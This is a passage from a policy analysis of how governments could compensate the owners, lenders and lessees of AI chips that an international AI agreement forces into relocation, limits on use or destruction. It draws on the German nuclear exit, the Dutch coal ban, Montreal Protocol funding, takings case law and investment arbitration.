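Repaying the whole loan would protect the lender from a loss that the state did not cause. The chips would have earned only $26 million without the state's intervention, so the lender was already $6 million short. Ramzanali points out that much private lending to AI companies ultimately comes from pension funds and insurers, which would make ministers reluctant to let lenders lose money. He still argues against bailing out AI firms or their financiers in a crash, and thinks any relief should bring the public something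 in return, such as shares.

Paying the lender first is therefore the best starting point. But the owner then gets nothing and has little reason to declare chips that are easy to hide. Reserving 5% for the owner would remedy this cheaply. Lenders can help too, because they want to know where their collateral is. In the United States they normally file a public notice of their claim, and a chip registry could start with those notices.

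The customer's contract complicates the division. Suppose a customer had agreed to pay rents worth $34 million after running costs, well above the current market. Had the chips not been destroyed, the lender would have received its full $32 million and the owner $2 million. Instead, the state's $26 million all goes to the lender, leaving it $6 million short and the owner with nothing. The customer saves $8 million because it can rent similar chips elsewhere at the lower market price. The state's $26 million is still the right total, since the other $8 million has only moved from the lender and owner to the customer. The law could make the customer hand over part of its saving or leave the matter to the contract.

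One company buys Nvidia chips with investors' money and leases them to SpaceX, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV*. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* reports that SpaceX must pay rent for five years even if the chips break or become obsolete. If a state destroyed the chips and compensated the leasing company while SpaceX kept paying rent, the investors would be paid twice. A law should deduct the compensation from the rent SpaceX still owes, unless the lease already does. Aircraft leases usually cover government requisition, and chip leases could copy those clauses.

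Shortfalls like the one in the example may become more common. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type relied on customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes a newer loan that runs for about five years, although the contracts behind it average only three. In the loan's last two years, repayment depends on what the chips can earn then.

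### Who owns the chips and where they stand

Most AI computing capacity belongs to a few US companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

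The United States' share is similar when measured by location. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up there, and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggled chips may explain part of the gap between China's two figures. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

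These figures can be used to estimate which countries would bear the cost, but a claims office could not use them to decide whom to pay. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally and warns that some clusters have joint owners or serve as collateral. The largest companies may also soon have more lenders, since Amazon, Google and Meta together had negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

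### Comparing the German payments with spending on AI

Germany's nuclear and coal payments total less than €8 billion (about $9 billion at $1.15 to the euro), even if LEAG receives the maximum. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spent Germany's total roughly every four days. At the end of October, they planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, close to the $725 billion planned in the spring.

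This comparison exaggerates the cost of compensation. The $720 billion to $740 billion includes spending on buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, much of which would stay useful under an agreement. It is also the price of new equipment, whereas compensation depends on residual value and how much of that value the agreement takes away. The loss also includes older chips, which this year's spending leaves out.

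A rough estimate can instead start from the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table uses the October 2026 H100 value of $33,000 for each one, and the earlier assumptions for three months without income and for a 25% fall in rent.

| Measure | H100-equivalents affected | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the smallest clusters | 200,000 (1%) | $3,000 | $0.6 billion |
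| Limiting the use of all chips | 20 million | $10,000 | $200 billion |
| Destroying all chips | 20 million | $33,000 | $660 billion |

The two larger totals are probably too high for that stock, because newer chips usually provide the same capacity for less money. Companies have also bought many more chips since 2025. Even so, the choice of measure affects the cost far more than these errors do. Moving 1% of the chips into existing data centres would cost much less than the German closures, and one government could easily pay for it. A general limit on use would cost over 20 times as much as the closures, which makes it much harder to decide who pays.

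### Host states or home states

The simplest rule is that the state where the chips are located pays for them. That state gives the order, inspects the building and can check that the chips are gone. Germany followed this rule when it paid Sweden's Vattenfall. But a country may host far more computing capacity than its budget can cover. The whole world also benefits, so a small host could reasonably object to its taxpayers bearing the cost alone.

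Alternatively, the owner's home state could pay, since it has collected taxes on the company's profits. But a company's home is easier to move than a data centre. If one country paid more than others, owners would move their chip-holding subsidiaries there before the deadline, so this rule would need an early cut-off date for ownership as well as for the chips. The home state would also be paying for chips that only another government can inspect.

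A third option is a fund that all parties to the agreement pay into. The table divides a $100 billion bill under each rule. It assumes that the bill is proportional to computing capacity and that the fund uses the same shares as the United Nations' regular budget, in which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

| Who pays | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host states | $72 billion | $10 billion | $18 billion |
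| Owners' home states | At least $71 billion | About $5 billion | Up to $24 billion |
| Fund with UN budget shares | $22 billion | $20 billion | $58 billion |

The United States would pay about the same whether host states or home states compensate owners, but a common fund would cut its bill by more than two-thirds. Other countries would then pay about $49 billion to the five largest US owners and their lenders, even if the entire US contribution also went to them. China would contribute about four times as much as its companies received. Few governments could defend such transfers to some of the world's richest companies, so a common fund makes sense only if it excludes those companies or if the United States pays a much larger share.

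### The fund that paid China to stop making CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays developing countries' additional costs of giving these chemicals up. Developed countries contribute according to the scale used for UN dues. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the Fund's Executive Committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the payments alone.

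The fund can pay for the early retirement of factories. Like the coal and HFC-23 schemes, it has a cut-off date, and it excludes capacity installed after 25 July 1995. If a company in a developed country owns part of a factory, the fund reduces the grant by that share. This rule would solve the problem of rich owners in a chip fund, because a Google-owned data centre in Indonesia would get nothing, while a local owner could receive the full amount.

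In March 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million to end its production of CFCs. The agreement capped production at about 45,000 tonnes that year and lowered the cap each year until it reached zero in 2010. The payment comes to around $3,300 per tonne of the first cap. The first instalment was $20 million, and ten annual instalments of $13 million were to follow.

Before the committee released each later instalment, the World Bank had to verify that China had kept to the previous year's cap. Its experts visited the factories and compared production records with purchases of raw materials, stocks and sales. A factory that made more CFCs than it reported would have needed more carbon tetrachloride than its reported output required. The experts also checked that closed plants had dismantled their equipment.

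The fund paid the Chinese government, which could divide the money as it chose as long as it met the caps. The $150 million was final, so China bore the risk that closing the factories would cost more. China finished early, ending all production on 1 July 2007 except a small amount for medical inhalers.

Some CFC production later returned. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, probably because of unreported new production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public. Verification had worked while the World Bank was visiting known factories, but it did not stop people from starting new ones years later.

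Paying governments rather than chip owners would avoid the need for an international body to examine every loan and lease. It would also allow payment for smuggled chips in China, whose holders could hardly file claims themselves. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. A fund could pay China for each chip that inspectors saw destroyed, regardless of how it had arrived. This would reward some smugglers, so the payment should be lower.

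After closure, hidden chips would be harder to detect than secret CFC production. A secret CFC factory keeps buying raw materials and releases gas that scientists can measure from another country, but a small hidden cluster uses little except electricity. Inspectors would have to rely on the chip registry and keep looking long after the last payment.

Ten years of instalments would also be too slow for the owners. CoreWeave's interest costs reached $640 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and a company with such debts could default while it waited for its second instalment. The state should therefore pay each owner in full as soon as inspectors confirm that the chips have been destroyed, while the fund pays the state in instalments and holds some money back.

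Suppose a country gives up 200,000 chips worth $33,000 each, and the fund holds back 20% of the $6.6 billion payment for two years. A government that hid another 10,000 chips, worth $66,000 each on the black market, would gain $660 million but risk losing the $1.32 billion held back. The risk of losing that money deters hiding chips if the chance of discovery is above 50%. Like a buyback, withholding payment would do little to stop a government set on a secret AI project.

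A chip fund would also need far more money than the Multilateral Fund. Countries agreed on $965 million for that fund for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. One year's funding would buy fewer than 10,000 H100s at $33,000 each.

### Lump sums and claims commissions

The fourth method is for one state to pay another a lump sum, which a commission then divides among the owners. After the revolution of 1949, China seized property belonging to Americans. A US commission certified 384 claims, worth about $197 million without interest. In 1979 the two governments settled them all for $80.5 million, with $30 million due that year and the rest in five annual instalments. Claimants received about 41% of the certified value, three decades after losing their property.

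The United Nations set up a much larger commission in 1991 to compensate people and companies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims for $352 billion, awarded $52 billion and paid the awards from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Governments submitted most claims on behalf of their citizens. People who had been forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait could claim a fixed sum, starting at $2,500, with little evidence of their loss. The commission paid them before it paid large companies. The last payment, to Kuwait's state oil company, came in January 2022.

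A chip commission should copy the practice of paying fixed sums. It could pay small owners a published price for each working chip within weeks. It could take longer over clusters with several lenders and a disputed contract, and add interest for the delay.

A lump sum suits a country that hosts many foreign-owned chips, because it caps what the country pays and can settle claims that the owners might otherwise bring under investment treaties. But the owners then bear the risk that the sum won't cover their losses. If the governments agree on $10 billion and the commission certifies $15 billion of losses, every claimant receives about 67 cents for each dollar of certified loss.

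National claims commissions usually accept claims only from their own country's citizens and companies, which is a problem when a chip owner and its lender are from different countries. If the owner in the $32 million loan example were American and the lender Japanese, a US commission could pay the owner $26 million but could not pay the bank, which is the first and worst rule in the table. The agreement should let lenders of any nationality claim, or require the commission to hold the money until the owner and the lender have settled the debt.

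These methods could be combined. The United States could pay for the chips on its own territory, which account for more than two-thirds of the world's capacity, as Germany did for its power plants. A fund with the Multilateral Fund's ownership rule could help poorer hosts pay for locally owned chips. For foreign-owned chips outside the United States, host and home governments could agree on a lump sum and let a commission divide it.

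## Compensation claims in national courts

An owner who receives no payment, or thinks the payment too low, will usually go to a national court first. Courts in different countries apply different tests, but they tend to consider whether the state seized the property or only limited its use, whether the owner could have foreseen the change, how heavy the loss was and whether competitors bore it too, and whether the law gave owners time to adjust. Weighing these factors, courts granted German nuclear operators a small part of what they wanted and rejected RWE's and Uniper's claims over the Dutch coal ban.

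### Which losses Germany had to make good

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged Germany's 2011 nuclear exit in the Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that it was an expropriation, which would have made compensation compulsory. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the court rejected this argument because an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or for someone else, and Germany had only limited what the owners could do with their reactors. Under the German constitution, such a limit normally requires no compensation, even if it makes the property almost worthless.

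Under this definition, a law ordering the destruction of AI chips would probably not count as expropriation, but a law that handed the same chips to a state-run data centre would. The owner would lose the chips either way but have an automatic right to payment only in the second case. The court explained that when a state takes something away without keeping it, the reason is usually that the thing is a burden on the public, and gave a ban on importing certain dog breeds as an example. A law ordering the destruction of chips would fit that description.

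The court still held that when a law deprives owners of specific property that nobody else acquires, parliament must consider whether the burden is reasonable without compensation. For the nuclear exit, the answer differed between three kinds of loss.

| Loss | Size | Did Germany have to make it good? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output that a 2010 law had allowed | About 1,804 terawatt-hours, or 12 years per plant | No | Parliament had granted it for policy reasons only months earlier |
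| Output allowed since 2002 that the owner could no longer produce | About 46 terawatt-hours for Vattenfall and 36 to 42 for RWE | Yes | It was part of the original phase-out deal, and competitors could use all of theirs |
| Investments made because of the 2010 law | The court did not calculate it | Yes | The law had encouraged them |

Germany had to compensate the operators for less than 5% of the electricity they could no longer produce. Most of the €2.43 billion it later paid was for that electricity.

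The second loss involved electricity allowances. A 2002 law gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing, and owners could transfer unused amounts to newer plants. The 2011 law added closing dates, which left Vattenfall and RWE with too little capacity to use their allowances, while E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. Vattenfall and RWE could have sold their surplus only to those two competitors, who could largely have set the price, so the court did not consider a sale entirely reasonable. A chip law could create a similar problem if it forced small owners into a few data centres run by their competitors.

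For the third loss, the court also held that owners could rely on the 2010 law only from 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for it, until 16 March 2011, when a ministry announced a moratorium after Fukushima. An announcement could therefore end an owner's protection months before the new law took effect. General talk about an AI treaty would probably not end chip owners' protection, but a formal notice that the government intends to consolidate chips might.

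This judgment would support a government that restricted AI after an accident abroad. Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors, but the court accepted that parliament could respond to the public's lower tolerance for a high-risk technology. It still required payment for the wasted investments, because paying would not delay the closures. Compensating chip owners would not delay restrictions either, since it does not give anyone more computing power.

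German owners can't accept an unreasonable law and claim money afterwards. They have to challenge the law itself, and the Federal Constitutional Court then usually leaves parliament to choose the remedy. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix the nuclear phase-out law, and in 2020 it found that parliament still had not done so. To avoid such a delay, a chip owner would need a payment rule in the law from the start, or an interim court order within weeks.

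### The Dutch coal judgments

RWE and Uniper claimed that the Dutch coal ban violated their property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that RWE alone wanted €1.4 billion. The companies said the Dutch government had invited them to build the plants. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and the owners wanted compensation for bad investments. On 30 November 2022, the Hague District Court rejected all the claims in three judgments (Levashova, 2023, *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*).

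Foreseeability counted heavily against the owners. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, the court thought they could have expected a ban unless the plants' emissions fell very sharply before 2020. A parliamentary paper on the site Officiële Bekendmakingen quotes the court's general rule that a company, especially one in an international group, should follow developments that could lead to new restrictions. Under that rule, the company should be extra alert if society is already debating whether its activity is acceptable.

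This rule could hurt chip owners more than it hurt Uniper, which made its final decision to build in 2009, ten years before the ban. Owners buy new chips every few years, so if a government consolidated chips in 2030, most of the value would be in chips bought after the MIRI draft appeared in 2025. An owner could answer that a research group's proposal is a much weaker warning than a government's own climate targets. An owner could also argue that governments were encouraging data centres at the time, but a similar argument failed for the coal companies.

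Uniper appealed and lost again in June 2025, when the appeal court in The Hague held that the state did not have to compensate it for the ban's effect on its €1.6 billion plant near Rotterdam (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). The convention requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. If the state deprives someone of property, it normally has to pay. If it only regulates the property, lack of payment is one factor in that balance, along with the severity of the loss, foreseeability, and the ban's starting date and effectiveness.

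Uniper argued that the ban amounted to expropriation because the plant would be useless after 2030. The court looked at the whole business instead of the plant alone. Uniper would still hold a lease of about 79 years on an attractive industrial site, and it had told investors that its coal sites had useful grid connections and a future in hydrogen. A data centre owner could face the same difficulty, because a court could find that the state had not deprived the owner of the business if the owner still had a valuable building and grid connection.

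The newest Dutch plants got ten years' notice instead of money, or a quarter of an illustrative 40-year plant life. A quarter of a six-year chip life is 18 months. In that time, the owner of the 1,000 two-year-old H100s in the earlier example could earn about $20 million of their $45 million residual value, compared with about $5 million in the MIRI draft's 120 days. A government that relied on the Dutch judgments to justify paying nothing would therefore have to give much more notice than the draft does, and inspectors would have to monitor the chips during that period.

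### Land and personal property in US law

In the United States, the usual test for laws that limit the use of property comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court considered the economic effect on the owner, the investment-backed expectations that the law had upset, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking. The station could keep operating, and the Court measured the loss against the whole property rather than only the space above the roof.

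Owners usually lose under this test. In *Concrete Pipe and Products v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the Court cited cases in which losses of about 75% and 92.5% of a property's value were not enough on their own to require compensation. A limit on use that cut the rent of the H100s in the example by a quarter would reduce their value by only 30%. If a company lost 1,000 of its 4,000 chips, a court might also measure the loss against all 4,000.

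*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) is more favorable to owners. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and a later state law stopped him from building houses on them. The Court held that a law removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless older rules of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. But it said that owners of personal property (things other than land and buildings) should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless, because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely.

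The Court qualified this remark by adding that it applied at least to property whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That description fits Nvidia's unsold stock but not a cloud company's installed chips, which the company uses to provide a service. The cloud company's lawyers could argue that a complete shutdown is a taking under *Lucas*, but they would be asking a court to extend a rule that the Supreme Court has applied only to land.

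Personal property has the same protection as real property when the government physically takes it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a programme to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes raisins, just as it must when it takes a house. The strength of a chip owner's claim could therefore depend heavily on how the law is drafted. If officials collect the chips, *Horne* gives the owner a strong claim. If the law instead requires the owner to leave the chips in the rack and switch them off, the owner probably has to rely on *Penn Central*, even though the lost income may be the same.

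### Does a security motive remove the duty to pay?

The best-known support for the argument that a government owes nothing for removing a danger is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, the US Army destroyed oil terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. The government later paid for the companies' fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and the Supreme Court upheld its refusal. A government whose soldiers destroyed a data centre during an attack could rely on this case, but its situation would be very different under a treaty that gives owners 120 days to move their chips.

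A less famous wartime case, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), would help a government more. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to stop operating so that miners would move to more important work. The Court found no taking because the government had never taken possession of the mines. An order to switch off chips looks similar, but the mine owners still had their gold when the wartime order ended in 1945, while chips left off for three years would have lost most of their value.

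Courts have also ruled on the destruction of property in peacetime. Virginia ordered owners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court held in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) that the state did not have to pay for the trees' value. In *Department of Agriculture v. Mid-Florida Growers* (1988), Florida's highest court required payment when the state destroyed healthy citrus plants to stop another disease from spreading. It is hard to say which case an AI chip resembles more. One chip running weather forecasts is as harmless as a healthy tree, but a state would destroy it because thousands of such chips together could train a dangerous model.

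The bump-stock cases concern personal property that a government banned outright. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the US firearms agency decided that these devices were machine guns under existing law, and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them without payment. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected owners' claim for compensation because the ban on machine guns already limited their title. This reasoning is little help with chips, since no existing law bans owning them. The Supreme Court also undermined it in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), which held that bump stocks were not machine guns.

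Maryland's separate ban is the stronger precedent for a government. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), another appeals court found no taking because the law did not make owners hand their devices to the state or to anyone else. The court relied partly on the *Lucas* remark about personal property. A law that ordered owners to destroy their own chips could follow Maryland's approach, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a state can avoid *Horne* this way for property worth billions.

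Britain banned handguns after the 1996 Dunblane school shooting and paid owners for the guns and some accessories. A Liverpool dealer also sought compensation for its lost business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the claim in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000) because expected future income is not a possession protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments can sometimes use the case, but it does not show that Britain could have taken the guns without paying, because the state had already paid for them and that helped its case.

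A security motive makes it easier to restrict chips and may defeat a claim for lost business. It gives much less support for destroying working chips without compensation when no attack is under way.

### Chinese telecoms equipment and the H20

The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks is probably the closest precedent for a security law that makes lawfully bought electronics unusable. In the United States, Congress chose to reimburse carriers with up to 10 million customers for removing and replacing equipment obtained by 30 June 2020. It provided $1.9 billion, but eligible costs came to about $4.98 billion, so carriers could initially receive only about 40% of their costs. Congress authorised the other $3.08 billion four years later, in December 2024.

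In July 2020 Britain told carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government estimated that its restrictions would cost the industry up to £2 billion but did not offer to pay. Carriers had more than seven years, which was long enough to combine much of the work with normal upgrades. A notice period that long, like the one in the Dutch coal ban, is far too long for an urgent agreement on chips.

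The American programme is a more useful precedent, particularly for small owners. Many of the carriers were small rural companies that could not easily afford new equipment, and some said they would have to shut down parts of their networks without more money. But the programme paid for replacements, which chip owners might not be able to buy under an agreement. Congress also chose to provide the money, so the programme does not show that a court would have ordered payment.

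Nvidia received no compensation when the US restricted exports of its H20 chip, which the company had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the government was proposing to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

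An owner in Nvidia's position would struggle to win a takings claim. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an importer of semi-automatic rifles had no property right in selling them in the United States, because its business depended on a permit that the government could withdraw. Exporters depend on government permission too. Nvidia also kept the H20s and could sell them outside China, where one customer bought about $650 million worth in the following quarter. A company ordered to switch off installed chips under a global agreement would have no other market for them.

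### The lawsuits over data-centre moratoria

Several American cities and counties paused new data centres in 2026, and developers sued. The most important case for compensation began in Hill County, Texas, where officials voted three to two in May for a one-year pause. RCM Hill, a developer planning a 1,235-megawatt data centre, sued in federal court. According to National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company claimed $100 million and argued that the pause was a taking under both the *Penn Central* test and the stricter rule for a total loss of use. It also argued that Texas counties have no power to impose one.

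RCM Hill had not built anything. KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) reports that the company had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months and held contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. Its claim was therefore about 100 times what it had spent. The county's attorney had warned before the vote that the pause might be illegal.

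In early June the county repealed the pause and introduced a review process for large projects. According to the National Law Review, this quick retreat appears to support the argument that Texas counties lack broad power to stop projects. RCM Hill withdrew its suit in July, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 towards its legal fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. No court decided whether the pause was a taking. A small county had good reason to avoid the risk of a $100 million judgment, but its retreat is weak evidence of what a national government would owe.

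Elsewhere, developers have had more success with arguments about procedure and evidence than with property claims. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that a California court found too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency pause. A North Carolina judge ruled for a developer that had spent $11 million before Chatham County imposed a one-year ban (Beck, 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*). In Missouri, a developer won an injunction against Benton County but was denied one against Springfield because it had not shown irreparable harm (KSMU, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*).

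The developer DC BLOX spent about $23 million on land in Nashville. NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center* reports that the judge dismissed all nine of the company's claims, partly because it had not made clear which property right it was defending. The judge allowed it to revise three of them. In a separate dispute, a city board decided that the company had no right to build under the old zoning rules, according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*. An owner of installed chips could make its property right clear, because it could produce an invoice and a serial number for each chip.

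A claim against Phoenix tests the safety argument. A developer wants more than $54 million because the city now requires special permits for data centres. Arizona law requires payment when a new land-use rule lowers the value of property, unless the rule protects public health. According to KJZZ's *Court* (2026), the judge said that Phoenix would have to prove its rules necessary for public health to get the whole case dismissed, and set a hearing for 17 November. The Arizona law covers land, so it would not help someone who lost only chips. But a government defending a chip law could face a similar demand for proof, and some of its evidence about dangerous AI might be secret.

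Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) noted in late November that there was still little case law on data center moratoria. More may come, since developers have filed several federal suits. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) quotes a Columbia Law School expert who expects many more if the first ones succeed. Courts may also avoid deciding whether a moratorium is lawful. Goldberg's *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature* (2026) reports on a case in which a Michigan city argues that a one-year pause is not a final decision that a court can review.

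Even a ruling on takings would need to be applied to chips with care, because all these suits concern land and planned projects. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value once the ban ends. Chips left idle for that long never recover the value they lose.

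### What chip owners could claim

No court has ruled on the consolidation or destruction of AI chips. The table shows the most likely results if courts followed the existing cases and the law itself did not provide for payment.

| Measure | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in place | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Relocation | Weak claim for a short move, stronger if officials hold the chips | Possible claim if some owners bear much more than others | Depends on the delay and the notice |
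| Limit on use | Weak claim | Possible claim for investments the state had encouraged | Weak claim if owners could foresee the limit |
| Destruction | Strong claim if officials take the chips, uncertain if owners must destroy them | Probably some payment, but not as expropriation | Probably payment, unless the court treats chips as dangerous goods |

Inspectors enter private property, which could give owners a takings claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking where California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day. But the Court made an exception for reasonable safety inspections that come with a licence or permit, so a government could make inspection a condition of a data centre licence. It should also protect what inspectors learn, because in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Court held that disclosing a company's trade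 secrets could be a taking if the government had promised to keep them confidential.

Compensation for relocation is harder to predict because the legal test may not match the size of the owner's economic loss. An owner who moves chips to a private data centre still has them, so an American court would probably apply *Penn Central* even if the chips sat in storage for two years. If officials take the chips and store them, the owner can claim that the government has taken physical possession. A German court would expect the government to have a good reason for making one owner wait two years while a competitor kept operating.

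The cases disagree most about a permanent switch-off, the most extreme limit on use. The owner could cite *Lucas*, while the government would cite the gold-mine case. In the Netherlands, the result could depend on whether the owner still had a valuable building, so the same order could leave a company that owns its data centre without compensation while a company that rents space receives some.

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, destroying property usually seems to be a deprivation of property, which normally requires compensation. However, in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights treated the destruction of a banned book as regulation, because the state was removing something that its courts had found unlawful and dangerous. A government might try to describe chips in the same way, but it would have trouble explaining why identical chips in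 a monitored data centre could stay in use.

Chinese owners would depend much more on what the government decided to offer. Since 2004, China's constitution has allowed the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest if it follows the law and pays compensation. The Civil Code lets the state requisition movable property in emergencies but requires it to return the property afterwards and pay for any damage or loss. The Foreign Investment Law provides for fair and reasonable compensation when the state expropriates a foreign investor's investment.

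China's Administrative Licensing Law may be the most useful law for owners facing a limit on how their chips are used. If an authority withdraws a valid licence because the law or the circumstances have changed, it must compensate the holder for the resulting property loss. A company whose data centre licence Beijing withdrew under an AI agreement could rely on this rule. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law, so an owner could not bring an equivalent of the German constitutional complaint if the legislature ordered the destruction of chips without payment.

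## Compensation claims by foreign investors in arbitration

A foreign owner may be able to bypass the national courts. More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, and most of them let an investor from one country take the other country's government to arbitration. Vattenfall brought such a claim against Germany while its constitutional complaint was still pending, and ended up with €1.425 billion. RWE and Uniper brought claims against the Netherlands, and the American coal company Westmoreland brought one against Canada, but all three received nothing. The owners of most AI chips could not bring such a claim because no treaty covers them.

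### How a claim works

The investor has to establish four things. Its home state must have an investment treaty with the state that acted. Its asset must count as an investment, and installed chips usually do because most treaties cover every kind of asset. The state must have broken a promise in the treaty, and the breach must have caused a loss that the tribunal can calculate.

States usually promise foreign investors that they will pay for expropriation, treat them fairly and equitably, and not discriminate against them. Tribunals also recognise indirect expropriation, where the owner keeps legal title but loses nearly all of the value or control. Destroying the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would probably qualify, but a limit on use that cut their value by 30% probably would not. States also have some freedom to protect the public without paying compensation. In 2016 a tribunal rejected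 Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over health warnings on cigarette packets, although the rules had forced the company to withdraw several products.

Three arbitrators normally hear the case. The investor appoints one, the state appoints another, and the third presides. The arbitrators cannot repeal a law, but they can order the state to pay. Courts in other countries can then enforce the award against the state's commercial assets.

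Some tribunals have been more generous than American courts in compensating for lost future profits. In 2019 one ordered Pakistan to pay a mining company about $4 billion, plus interest, for a copper and gold mine it had never built. But tribunals often refuse to award forecast profits to a business that has never made a profit, so an AI company could not count on similar treatment for a planned product.

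### Vattenfall against Germany

Vattenfall owned half of the Krümmel reactor and two-thirds of Brunsbüttel, both of which Germany closed in 2011. In 2012 it filed a claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a United Nations list of investment cases, puts the claim at €4.7 billion.

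In 2018 the tribunal rejected Germany's argument that EU law forbids arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another. It never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. In 2020 the constitutional court found the amended nuclear law inadequate. Under that law, the operators would not have known their exact compensation until 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

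In March 2021 the government agreed to pay fixed sums to all four operators. The operators promised to withdraw every pending lawsuit, including the ICSID claim, and to take no further legal action. ICSID closed the case that November, more than nine years after Vattenfall had filed it. The table shows what the payments covered, according to Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b*.

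| Operator | Payment | Mainly for | Arbitration claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1.425 billion | Lost electricity sales | Yes |
| RWE | €880 million | Lost electricity sales, and some wasted investment | No |
| EnBW | €80 million | Wasted investment | No |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Wasted investment | No |

Vattenfall received about 30% of what it had claimed, and it is unclear how much the arbitration helped. RWE, a German company, could not use the treaty against its own government, yet the law implementing the settlement paid both companies €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer produce. The constitutional ruling, which benefited both, probably did more than the treaty to secure the payment, though the arbitration may have made Germany more eager to settle.

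Germany's 2021 settlement with energy companies had no consequences for its nuclear phase-out, according to three ministries quoted by Amelang (2021) in *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. An earlier Vattenfall claim, over permits for a coal plant in Hamburg, ended in 2011 with looser limits on the plant's use of river water. A government settling a claim over AI chips should pay cash, as Germany did in 2021, because looser limits on the chips could defeat the purpose of the agreement restricting them.

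### Coal claims against the Netherlands, Canada and Germany

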